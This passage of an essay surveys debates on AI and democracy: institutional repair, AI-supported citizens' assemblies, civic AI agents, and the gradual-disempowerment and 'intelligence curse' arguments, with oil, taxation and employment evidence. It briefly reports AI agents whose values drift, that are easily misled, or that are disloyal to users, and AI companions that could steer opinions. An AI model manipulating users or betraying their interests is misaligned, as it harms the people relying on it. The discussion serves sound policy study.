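| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
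| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters but still guessed too low on both tests. The researchers' largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

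These results weaken the slow-diffusion argument less than they might appear to, because the mathematics and programming scores measure what AI can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how quickly people adopt it. More than nine in ten work tasks still involved no AI at the end of 2025, and Todd finds no large effects on employment or economic output so far. Revenue is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion, since businesses rarely keep paying for software they don't use.

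Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) claims that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. A tie is compatible with the prediction, which assumes that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, but the bots closed the gap in about a year.

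A more serious problem for this position is that AI can diffuse slowly through institutions but quickly among everyone who deals with them. A tax office has to test a system, buy it and retrain its staff, whereas a taxpayer only has to open an app. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay for the Knight Institute, that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They are discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a citizen making a lawful appeal need not wait either. If citizens start using AI years before the agency does, the agency's slow adoption makes the backlog worse.

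Adapting gradually also assumes that a society can still correct its mistakes. People have to notice a harm, argue about it and elect someone to fix it, and officials have to carry out the new policy. AI could weaken this process at several points. Most earlier tools of persuasion sent one-way messages and worked poorly, but an AI companion could earn a person's trust over months before steering their opinions. Nobody yet knows how well this would work. Companies that profit from AI can lobby against the competition and campaign finance laws that repair requires, and a leader who could rely on obedient software would meet less resistance from officials. By the time the evidence of harm is clear, a country may have lost some of its ability to respond.

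Supporters of repair can answer that the alternatives depend on the same institutions. A ban on AI in courts and a new citizens' assembly with legal powers would both need a legislature to authorize them and officials to carry them out. Governments could act faster through emergency orders, but Kapoor and Narayanan warn that these bypass democratic accountability and would tend to expand as AI improved. That is a strong reason for caution in a country at risk of autocratic legalism. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the ordinary process works poorly in the United States, where they say "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" have hobbled the state. They propose fixing that process, which is itself slow work.

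Their emphasis has also changed. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and called for "dramatic institutional change", though they still held that people and organisations would set the pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a break with past patterns, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues do not think AI can yet do such open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote in the group's first tests. The original essay advises being ready to switch course if that changes. This would be difficult with openly released models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

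## The case for new ways of taking part and deciding

Repair restores a court or an electoral commission to the condition it was in before it was damaged. Supporters of new procedures think that condition was already poor, because many democratic institutions and procedures date from the 19th century and reflect what was practical then. Britain, for example, opened most civil service posts to competitive examination in 1870 and adopted the secret ballot in 1872. Voters at the time could tell the government little more than which candidate they preferred, once every few years, and no ministry could have asked a million people about a bill and read the answers.

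Geoff Mulgan, a former head of policy in the British prime minister's office, has made this case for years. His essay *Democracy as collective intelligence* argues that digital technology transformed friendship, finance and work, while the organisation of democracy hardly changed. In *How to reverse the democratic doom loop and start a hope loop*, Levin describes a cycle in which politicians who face a distrustful public fall back on top-down management or avoid hard decisions. Public services then get worse, and trust falls further.

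An old procedure is not necessarily a bad one, though. Most of these reformers favour choosing people by lot, a method that comes from ancient Athens. They need to show that the old forms cause democracy's problems, and the evidence for that is mixed. Mulgan (2026), in *Democracy is stuck in the 19th century*, notes that countries with proportional representation have pretty much all the problems that afflict Britain, so some may think a new voting system an inadequate response. But if countries with different voting systems share the same problems, the cause may lie outside institutional design, in economic stagnation for example, as supporters of repair maintain.

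### Changing one function at a time

Mulgan and Fischer's *Work in Progress* (October 2026), a guest paper for the British think tank Demos, treats democracy as a system of connected functions, including elections, decision-making, public services, scrutiny, knowledge and citizen participation. It draws on more than 50 examples of democratic innovation from over 25 countries. Dividing democracy into functions lets reformers ask which one is failing and change the procedure behind it, instead of arguing about whether democracy as a whole works. Changing one function can also affect another. For example, making it easier to take part gives decision-makers more to read.

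The Swiss city of Aarau changed the way residents vote on local spending. It used a method called equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can cover the cost between them. Suppose 1,000 voters have 100,000 francs to spend on projects that cost 20,000 each, and 600 of the voters live in the north of the city:

- If the city funds the projects with the most votes, the 600 northerners can win all five.
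- Under equal shares, the 400 southerners control 40,000 francs and can pay for two projects of their own.

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that fairer voting methods in Aarau and elsewhere produced more winning projects and spread them more evenly across the city. The finding comes from a chapter by Pournaras, who develops such voting systems.

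In Japan, people can describe a problem to an AI chatbot run by the political party Team Mirai, which uses these conversations to make law, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). The party still has to win seats and votes in parliament like any other, so the chatbot adds a source of ideas without changing who legislates. It collects problems only from people who choose to use it.

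Mulgan and Fischer also call for public investment in "cognitive infrastructure", the shared systems through which a government learns and reasons. In *Knowledge Twins*, Mulgan (2026) proposes one candidate, the "knowledge twin". It would combine data, research findings, forecasts and the practical knowledge of people who do the work into a model of, say, the causes of poverty. Every law or spending programme rests on beliefs about cause and effect, which often nobody writes down. With a knowledge twin, ministers would still decide, but citizens could more easily examine the reasoning behind a promise. That benefit depends on the government publishing the model, which would otherwise give officials another advantage over the public.

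Governments can adopt new ways of taking part and deciding while still repairing existing institutions. In *Repairing, Reviving, and Upgrading Democracies in the Age of AI*, Helbing and Mahajan (2025) argue that democracy depends on adaptability, and that recent changes have damaged decentralised decision-making, open information and the ability to correct mistakes. As Pournaras and colleagues summarise the proposal, governments would repair safeguards such as the rule of law, revive weakened practices such as public deliberation, and upgrade democracy with additions such as new voting methods and AI-supported discussion. A country without independent courts would be unwise to start with the upgrades.

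### Assemblies with AI support

*Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) describes four developments that could work together: representative deliberation, AI augmentation, democracy as a service and platform democracy.

Representative deliberation covers citizens' assemblies and similar bodies. A lottery gives everyone in the population a roughly equal chance of selection, and between 40 and 800 people take part. Organisers pay them for their time, often 40 hours or more, and help with childcare so that people with little free time can also take part. A government usually sets the question, such as whether to keep building nuclear power plants. Members read briefings, question experts and interest groups, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and agree on an answer. Ovadya suggests that people with this much time and information may be harder to manipulate than busy voters.

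AI augmentation means using software to translate between members, summarise evidence, take over some of the facilitator's work and look for points of agreement. Polis, a system that predates today's language models, shows how the search for agreement can work. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software sorts them into groups with similar voting patterns, then looks for statements that do well in every group. One of its measures multiplies the share of each group that agrees. Here is an invented case with a group of 800 people and a group of 200:

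| Statement | Agreement among the 800 | Agreement among the 200 | Agreement overall | Product of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A simple count ranks statement A first, while Polis's measure ranks B well ahead. That measure protects the smaller group but comes close to giving it a veto. Someone has to choose the measure, and that choice can matter as much as anything the participants say.

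Other uses of AI raise the question of how much of the work people should still do. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* places AI tools on a spectrum from those that strengthen people's ability to deliberate to those that substitute for it. An AI facilitator that invites quiet members to comment is near the strengthening end, while one that writes the group's conclusions is near the substituting end. The same tool can have either effect depending on the setting.

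The main attraction of AI here is scale. In a country of 50 million adults, one assembly of 100 people every month would involve 1,200 people a year, so almost nobody would ever serve. For half of all adults to serve once in 50 years, the country would need 5,000 such assemblies a year, and trained facilitators are scarce and expensive. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has speculated that AI could make something like this possible, with much of the population taking turns in a rolling series of assemblies. *AI and Democratic Publics* describes her idea but objects that deliberation is only one aspect of democracy. Trials have tested parts of the idea, mostly on a far smaller scale.

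Under democracy as a service, specialist organisations run these processes for governments, much as private companies already supply voting machines. They can apply lessons from one country in another, and they give the assembly some independence from the body that commissions it. However, that body still pays the organisers and usually writes the question.

Platform democracy applies the same method to technology companies. Ovadya argues that companies such as Meta and Google have too much power over billions of people, but that giving all of it to governments is also dangerous because political leaders want to stay in power. He proposes that companies instead commission assemblies of the people their products affect. Meta ran one on trade-offs between privacy and security, in 32 countries and 19 languages. An AI company could hold one every quarter to update its model specification. *Democratic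 AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write rules for a model, as promising first steps.

An assembly convened by a company may not bind that company, which can end it when it is no longer useful. Ovadya helped Twitter prepare a pilot, but it stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. The political economist Andrew Hall raises this objection in *Building Political Superintelligence*, which describes AI companies' model specifications as "memos written by enlightened leaders". The company that writes a specification also interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it the next day. Hall would prefer a convention at which companies, researchers, civil society and governments negotiate binding limits. Failing that, a company could promise that, if its competitors did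 the same, it would accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work.

### A democratic counterpart to the AI laboratory

The writer Georg Diez objects to leaving the design of new institutions to AI companies. In *Frontier Politics*, Diez (2026) describes the frontier laboratory as the institution that now shapes the future, and one that has no counterpart in democracy. Frontier laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most advanced AI models. They experiment constantly and without democratic oversight, while parliaments, parties and public administrations remain, in Diez's words, "radically analog". Diez thinks better ideas should come from people in politics and civil society, who would first have to learn much more about the technology.

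Diez wants public bodies to copy some of the AI laboratories' habits. Diez takes three from an account by Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee: good ideas can come from anyone, people are promoted for having ideas and carrying them out, and teams act without waiting for a master plan. A public body that worked this way might try several versions of a benefits procedure at once and keep the best.

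These habits don't settle who would be chosen or whom the results would bind, and some are poorly suited to government. A company can abandon a failed product, but if a government experiment fails and a claimant loses a month's income, the claimant has a right to complain and be repaid. A democratic laboratory would therefore need to limit what it tests, publish its results and let people appeal, which would make it slower than the companies it was meant to match.

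*The Infrastructural Transformation of the Public* (Diez and Beer, 2026) extends the argument to the systems that states use to gather information and act on it. Private firms built many of these systems, and no public authorised the aims they serve. One remedy is public ownership. Switzerland, for example, has a public AI model, Apertus, which *Rewiring Democracy Series on The Renovator* (Schneier, 2026) lists among real examples of democratic technology. Diez and Beer agree that ownership matters but do not think it guarantees good use. A government that owns a model can still use it badly, so citizens also need some control over what the model does.

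### AI agents that work for citizens

Assemblies give a few hundred people time and expert help. Another proposal would give some of that help to everyone, through AI agents that act for individual citizens. An agent could explain the rules for a benefit and help with the application. It could warn its user that a video is fake or that a message is designed to provoke anger. It could also help people organise, for example by finding 300 tenants in different buildings who have the same complaint about the same landlord.

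Hall goes further and imagines a tireless delegate that watches council and school board meetings, files public comments and tracks what elected representatives do between elections. Voters rarely have time for this, which lets representatives drift towards their own views or those of special interests. Newspapers once reduced the problem. Hall cites a study by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that heavier press coverage made American voters better informed and their legislators work harder.

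There is some evidence for the benefits. The economist Lionel Page, in *AI and democracy: friend or foe?* (October 2026), cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false. An ordinary internet search helped about as much, so the advantage of an agent would have to come from saving effort or doing things a search engine can't. Page's other example comes closer to showing such an advantage. In 2016, Brazilian activists built a program called Rosie that checks the expenses of members of parliament and publishes suspicious claims. This gives citizens a short list to look at instead of thousands of receipts, which few would ever read.

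An agent of this kind has to be both capable and widely available. If only those who can pay have a strong agent, the proposal would widen the gap between citizens who already know how to deal with the state and those who don't. Open access to strong models, either public ones or ones that anyone can download, would help. The models also need good sources. Hall's research group found that AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers.

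The agent must also be loyal to its user, which is harder. Hall describes three ways in which loyalty can fail:

- An agent's values can shift as it works. In one experiment, agents given repetitive, grinding tasks more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. Hall does not suggest that they were conscious or rebelling, but a delegate whose politics depends on its workload is a poor delegate.
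- Other people can fool it. Hall tested AI on shareholder votes and found that it could match professional advisers quite well, but that small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its recommendation.
- The company that supplies the model can change the agent's behaviour at any time. A user who asks it to file a complaint against that company can't be sure what it will do.

For the last of these, Hall proposes something like the duty a lawyer owes a client, with technical checks that would reveal a breach. Page relies more on competition and transparency to keep companies from steering what their agents tell people. Competition helps only if users can tell that an agent is disloyal, which is difficult when the agent has simply left something out.

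A loyal agent must also keep its user's information secret. Page estimates that the East German secret police had about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. AI agents could now do that work. An agent that knows its user well enough to represent them politically would already hold the information an authoritarian state wants, so a government that could demand the agent's records would not need its own surveillance system.

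### What people cannot hand over

The more cautious supporters of civic agents would let an agent inform, warn and carry messages, but say people must set the agenda, form a common will and make the final choice themselves. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) similarly looks for uses of language models in the informal public sphere, where people seek information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

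Each part of the limit has its own reason. Whoever sets the agenda decides which problems get attention, and an agent that infers the agenda from its user's past concerns will miss problems the user hasn't thought about yet. People form a common will by arguing, bargaining and sometimes changing their minds, but agents that negotiate over fixed preferences leave out the changing of minds. People have to make the final choice themselves for the same reason that software can't replace a vote.

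Hall accepts a larger role for AI agents, which might suggest how to vote or even serve as policymakers alongside human supervisors. Hall wants human approval only where it is essential, because requiring it for every decision would waste AI's speed. Hall's own results suggest caution for now. When a group of agents with different goals tried to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

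The limit is also hardest to keep at the start of the process. If a council publishes 400 items a month and an agent shows its user five, the agent has already set much of that person's agenda. Users could at least see and change the rule it used to choose the five.

### Adding to elected bodies or taking over their powers

The proposals differ most in how much power they would move, and from whom.

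| Proposal | Who takes part | What they decide | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-shares budgeting | Residents who vote | How to spend a fixed sum | The city, under rules it adopted |
| Government-run assembly | People drawn by lot | An answer to a set question | Usually nobody, since the government can decline |
| Company-run assembly | People drawn by lot from those affected | Platform rules or a model's values | The company, for as long as it agrees |
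| Agents for citizens | Anyone with an agent | What to ask, claim or contest | Nobody new |
| Negotiated limits on AI companies | Companies, researchers, civil society and governments | Who may do what with powerful AI | The companies that sign, if someone can enforce the terms |

Helbing and Mahajan would add their upgrades to a system that keeps its checks and balances, and Mulgan and Fischer still count elections among democracy's functions. Ovadya focuses mostly on decisions that no elected body now controls, such as the values of a model used in a hundred countries, so companies would be the ones to give up power. A national parliament might still object that regulating those companies is its job. Landemore's rolling assemblies point towards citizens governing themselves more directly, and Diez wants to reinvent everything, including parliaments and parties.

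The underlying disagreement is about what makes a decision legitimate. Ovadya argues that an assembly drawn by lot has legitimacy because it resembles the population far more closely than an elected chamber does. But voters can remove an elected chamber, and they have no similar control over an assembly that disbands after its last session. Ovadya also thinks China might accept such assemblies, because they do not directly threaten its leaders so long as the state controls how the results are broadcast. Resembling the population is evidently not enough for legitimacy if someone else chooses the question and decides what happens to the answer. An assembly with real powers could even give a leader with autocratic ambitions a way around parliament.

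Assemblies that only advise avoid this danger but are easy to ignore. Youngs (2026) concludes in *Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies* that participative democracy has firmly arrived in Europe but needs a "radically new phase" to have more far-reaching impact. Giving assemblies more power usually requires the consent of the politicians who would lose it. Mulgan calls this the "Catch-22" of democratic reform, because the people who must approve a change did well under the old system.

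In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, a small permanent council of citizens chooses questions for larger assemblies drawn by lot to discuss. The elected parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. This compromise gives citizens some control over the agenda while leaving the final vote with representatives whom voters can remove.

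## The case for rebuilding citizens' bargaining power

The parliament of Ostbelgien must answer its citizens' assemblies under a rule that it adopted itself and could repeal. Supporters of a fourth position think governments keep such rules for decades largely because they need the people they govern, and they expect AI to reduce that need. Repaired courts and new assemblies might then work as designed while governments had less and less reason to act on their rulings and recommendations.

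Two works set out the argument at length. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI steadily improves, even without a sudden takeover or any AI system seeking power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that a state that relies on income from AI would come to resemble one that relies on oil. The title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to do less for their ordinary citizens than poorer neighbours with more varied economies.

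### From being needed to being heard

The argument runs as follows:

1. States answer to citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and obey most laws without coercion.
2. Citizens can withhold these things, or threaten to, and governments make concessions to keep their cooperation.
3. AI can do a growing share of the work, generate the profits that the state taxes, and take over jobs in administration and security.
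4. The less a government needs from its citizens, the less it loses by ignoring them.
5. Courts, elections and parliaments can all return to their earlier form without bringing that need back. Governments may therefore become less responsive even after a perfect restoration.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between the influence people exert on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and the influence they have because things stop working without them. It is easy to overlook how much the second kind matters, because no society has ever had to do without it. Even a dictator who can cancel elections has to find people to staff the secret police, and can't treat soldiers' families too badly without risking a mutiny.

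Governments also have a reason to invest in people whose work they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of public schooling, which they credit with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations after autocratic governments invested in it. But one of the studies they cite, Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), finds that governments often expanded primary schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience. Those governments feared what the population might do to them. That is also a kind of dependence, but it has little to do with skilled labour.

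AI could replace some of citizens' contributions sooner than others. Software can already do some office work, including in government. Governments would next come to depend less on taxes from workers if profits from AI grew faster than wages. Soldiers and police officers are harder to replace, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe autonomous military systems as still largely in development. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, so replacing them would matter most if a leader tried to seize power through state agencies run by AI.

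Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this loss might be harder to reverse than earlier ones. They use the sociologist Michael Mann's division of social power into economic, ideological, military and political. In the past, people who lost power in one area could often fight back in another. When the rich captured a government, for instance, the poor could still spread new ideas or threaten unrest. AI could weaken ordinary people in all four areas at once, through automation, persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the state would come to depend on the few companies that control the leading models, and those companies would gain some of the leverage that citizens had lost.

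This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government that keeps human analysts may fear falling behind a hostile neighbour. Employers and students also have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over, so the replacement happens sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to a world in which humans can't command enough resources to survive, but the case about democracy doesn't require anything that extreme. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats human-level AI breaking democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very large consequences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond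 to a version of this objection by saying that their mechanisms don't require AI to automate human work fully. A government that still needs its citizens, but less than before, has more room to ignore them, although nobody knows how much more.

### What oil does to governments

If governments respond to citizens because they depend on them, then governments whose income doesn't come from their citizens should be less democratic. Oil is the obvious test, because a state can earn a fortune from it while employing few people and taxing hardly anyone.

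Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's level of democracy from 0 to 10 and found that countries with larger oil exports relative to their economies tended to have lower scores five years later, after allowing for income and the earlier score. Ross estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil.

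Ross also found tentative support for three explanations. Governments with oil money tax lightly and spend freely on patronage, which dampens demands for a say in government. They can also afford more repression. And their economies grow without moving many people into the skilled and industrial jobs where workers become educated and organised. The last explanation is closest to Drago and Laine's fear that AI might produce growth that needs few workers of any kind.

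Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing Kuwait with Denmark reveals little about the effects of oil, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. A country with weak institutions may fail to develop other industries, and so end up both autocratic and reliant on oil without one causing the other. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked 168 countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it grew more reliant on oil and minerals. They found that over the long run countries did not become less democratic, and if anything became more so.

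Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that such a long period hides a break in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry and began to receive the money directly. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing for this break, and found that oil had made autocracies less likely to become democratic after it.

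This exchange supports a narrower claim than the one Drago and Laine need. Oil money that rulers control directly seems to help autocrats stay in power. There is much less evidence that it ruins established democracies, and Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, remains one. AI profits would also reach the state less directly, since most would go first to companies. A government that wants to tax those companies has to keep them in business, which gives it a reason to protect contracts and property, though not necessarily to listen to voters. A government that owned the AI systems would be more like the oil states after nationalisation.

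### Taxes, riots and the vote

Comparisons between countries can't settle whether taxing people makes them demand more from a government, but an experiment can come closer. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) reports one from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Jonathan Weigel worked with a campaign that collected property tax door to door in a randomly chosen subset of 356 neighbourhoods. For most residents, it was the first time the state had registered them or collected a formal tax from them.

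The share of people who paid the tax rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Political participation was about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, higher than in the untaxed neighbourhoods. Weigel counted residents as participating if they attended town hall meetings held by the provincial government or submitted an evaluation of its performance. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

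Nearly nine in ten people in the taxed neighbourhoods still did not pay, which suggests that a visible attempt to collect tax was enough to change how residents saw the government. But the experiment measured what citizens asked for and did not establish that the government gave them more. It also introduced a tax in a very poor city, whereas Drago and Laine's scenario involves rich countries where lifelong taxpayers gradually matter less to the budget. People there might keep making demands out of habit long after the fiscal reason for doing so had faded.

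The history of voting rights is another test, because rulers who extended the vote gave away power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers did so to prevent revolution. An elite could promise to share its wealth, but it could break that promise once the unrest had passed. Giving people the vote made the promise believable because it changed who would make later decisions.

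Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the idea on Britain in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). Farm labourers rioted across southern England in 1830 and 1831, shortly before an election fought mainly over parliamentary reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Voters closer to the violence were more likely to elect candidates who supported reform, and parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

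Many of those rioters were destroying threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. Employers needed them less than before, but they still had leverage because they frightened the voters. They gained little, because the 1832 act mostly gave the vote to middle-class men and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. Their leverage also depended on the state's limited ability to watch the countryside and stop a riot before it began, a limit that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to remove.

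Elites also had motives other than fear of revolt for extending the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), argue that part of Britain's elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to provide public goods, such as clean water in the growing cities, instead of handing out favours. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), which covers European countries between 1820 and 1938, finds strong evidence that the threat of revolution prompted reform. It also finds weaker evidence that war did, which fits the claim that states reward people they need as soldiers.

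If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the vote matters because it still gives people power after the threat has passed. Retired people, for example, do little paid work, pay less tax than they once did and will never serve in the army. Yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, and pensioners' votes appear to be enough to deter most politicians from cutting them.

Supporters of the bargaining-power argument can answer that pensioners live in a society that runs on other people's work. Pensioners' children would object if a government stopped paying their parents, and younger workers expect pensions of their own. No country has yet had an electorate in which most people's work was unnecessary to the economy. The example of pensioners still shows that the vote gives people some power apart from their work, so citizens' influence need not fall as much as their economic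 value.

### Whether employers need people less yet

Employment data are the easiest place to look for signs that people are needed less. Studies from the United States, France and Canada have mixed results.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the American company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could do the tasks involved, and compares changes in employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with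 the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than job losses. It was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of workers. Employment held steady or rose where people mostly use AI to support their own work.

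This roughly matches the sequence Drago and Laine predict, in which companies stop hiring at the bottom and then replace people higher up, a process they call pyramid replacement. So far the data fit only the first stage, and even there AI may not be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as facts about employment, not estimates of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, reject AI as the explanation, partly because hiring in exposed jobs was already slowing when ChatGPT appeared.

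Two facts make it harder to attribute the whole decline to older trends. By November 2022, exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline took them below it. The gap also kept growing, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked.

The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more sharply since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending as well, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and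 other firms. Firms seem to be keeping their existing workers while hiring fewer newcomers. In a separate survey of about 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais found that employers expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

Canada's statistics agency is more doubtful. One of its studies found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider slowdown (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Another of the agency's studies, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI.

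Research from the Bank of Canada is less reassuring. It found that unemployed people in the occupations most exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than those in the least exposed ones. According to The Logic, the estimated gap in job-finding rates widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, while workers in both groups left or lost their jobs at almost the same rate. The bank's researchers caution that AI alone may not have caused the wider gap.

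None of these studies describes a workforce that employers could do without. Total employment is holding up in all three countries, and a large strike would still do serious damage. But employment is an imperfect measure of bargaining power. An employee who keeps a job but knows that software could do it next year is in a weak position to ask for a raise or join a strike, and payroll records wouldn't show the change. Conversely, a young graduate who can't find office work may train as an electrician and end up harder to replace.

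Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major business decisions that AI systems make and the role of AI in the police and army. They would also track labour's share of national income, which, by the figures they cite, has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. A long and steep fall in that share would be much better evidence for their argument than a shortage of junior jobs.

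### If labour's share were to halve

A simple calculation shows what such a fall might do to a government's budget. Suppose a government raises 25 per cent of national income in tax. It taxes income from work at 30 per cent and raises the rest from income from capital, such as profits, rent and interest. Now suppose labour's share falls from 60 to 30 per cent of national income.

| | Labour earns 60% | Labour earns 30% |
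|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour, as a share of national income | 18% | 9% |
| Tax needed from capital, as a share of national income | 7% | 16% |
| Capital's share of national income | 40% | 70% |
| Tax rate on capital | 17.5% | 22.9% |
| Share of all revenue that comes from labour | 72% | 36% |

The budget is manageable. A 22.9 per cent tax rate on capital is only about five points higher than before and still lower than the rate on wages. A government could pay for the same schools and hospitals, and citizens might notice little difference at first.

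The larger change is in whom the government has to keep happy. Before the shift, nearly three-quarters of its revenue came from millions of workers. Afterwards, almost two-thirds comes from capital, whose ownership is usually far more concentrated. If a handful of AI companies earned 30 of capital's 70 percentage points, they would pay about 6.9 per cent of national income in tax, or 27 per cent of government revenue. They could threaten to move profits abroad or build their next data centre in another country, and the government would have to take the threat seriously.

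Few employees can refuse to pay income tax, because employers deduct it from their wages. Employees' leverage comes from being able to stop the work that generates both the wages and much of the profit. In an economy that depends on their work, a general strike would endanger most of the government's revenue. When AI earns the profits, a strike might not interrupt those profits at all.

The result depends heavily on growth. Suppose AI doubles national income, from 100 to 200, while total wages stay at 60. Labour's share has halved, but workers still pay 18 in tax. If the government kept spending 25, owners of capital would have to pay only 7 of their 140 in tax, a rate of 5 per cent, and workers would still provide 72 per cent of the revenue. The state would come to depend more on taxes from capital only as it spent more of the new income. Governments have generally spent more as their countries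 grew richer, and the case for doing so would be strong if many people had lost their jobs.

The example also leaves out taxes on spending, such as value added tax, which ordinary people would still pay. But if their income came from the government, those taxes would mostly give the government back its own money.

### Something to withhold

Most proposals for a world with less work concentrate on replacing lost income. That is not enough to restore citizens' bargaining power, because someone else can withdraw the income. Citizens also need something they can withhold. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a payment could make matters worse, because people who once supported the state with their taxes would depend on it for their living, giving the state economic leverage over them. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

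Taxing capital does least to meet the test. It raises money for the public, but the companies that pay the tax, rather than citizens, have something to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using part of the revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. That would help preserve citizens' bargaining power if those sectors relied on the people they employed. A nurse whom a hospital can't replace has leverage even if a subsidy pays the wages, but someone in a job invented just to employ them has none, because nobody would suffer if they stopped working.

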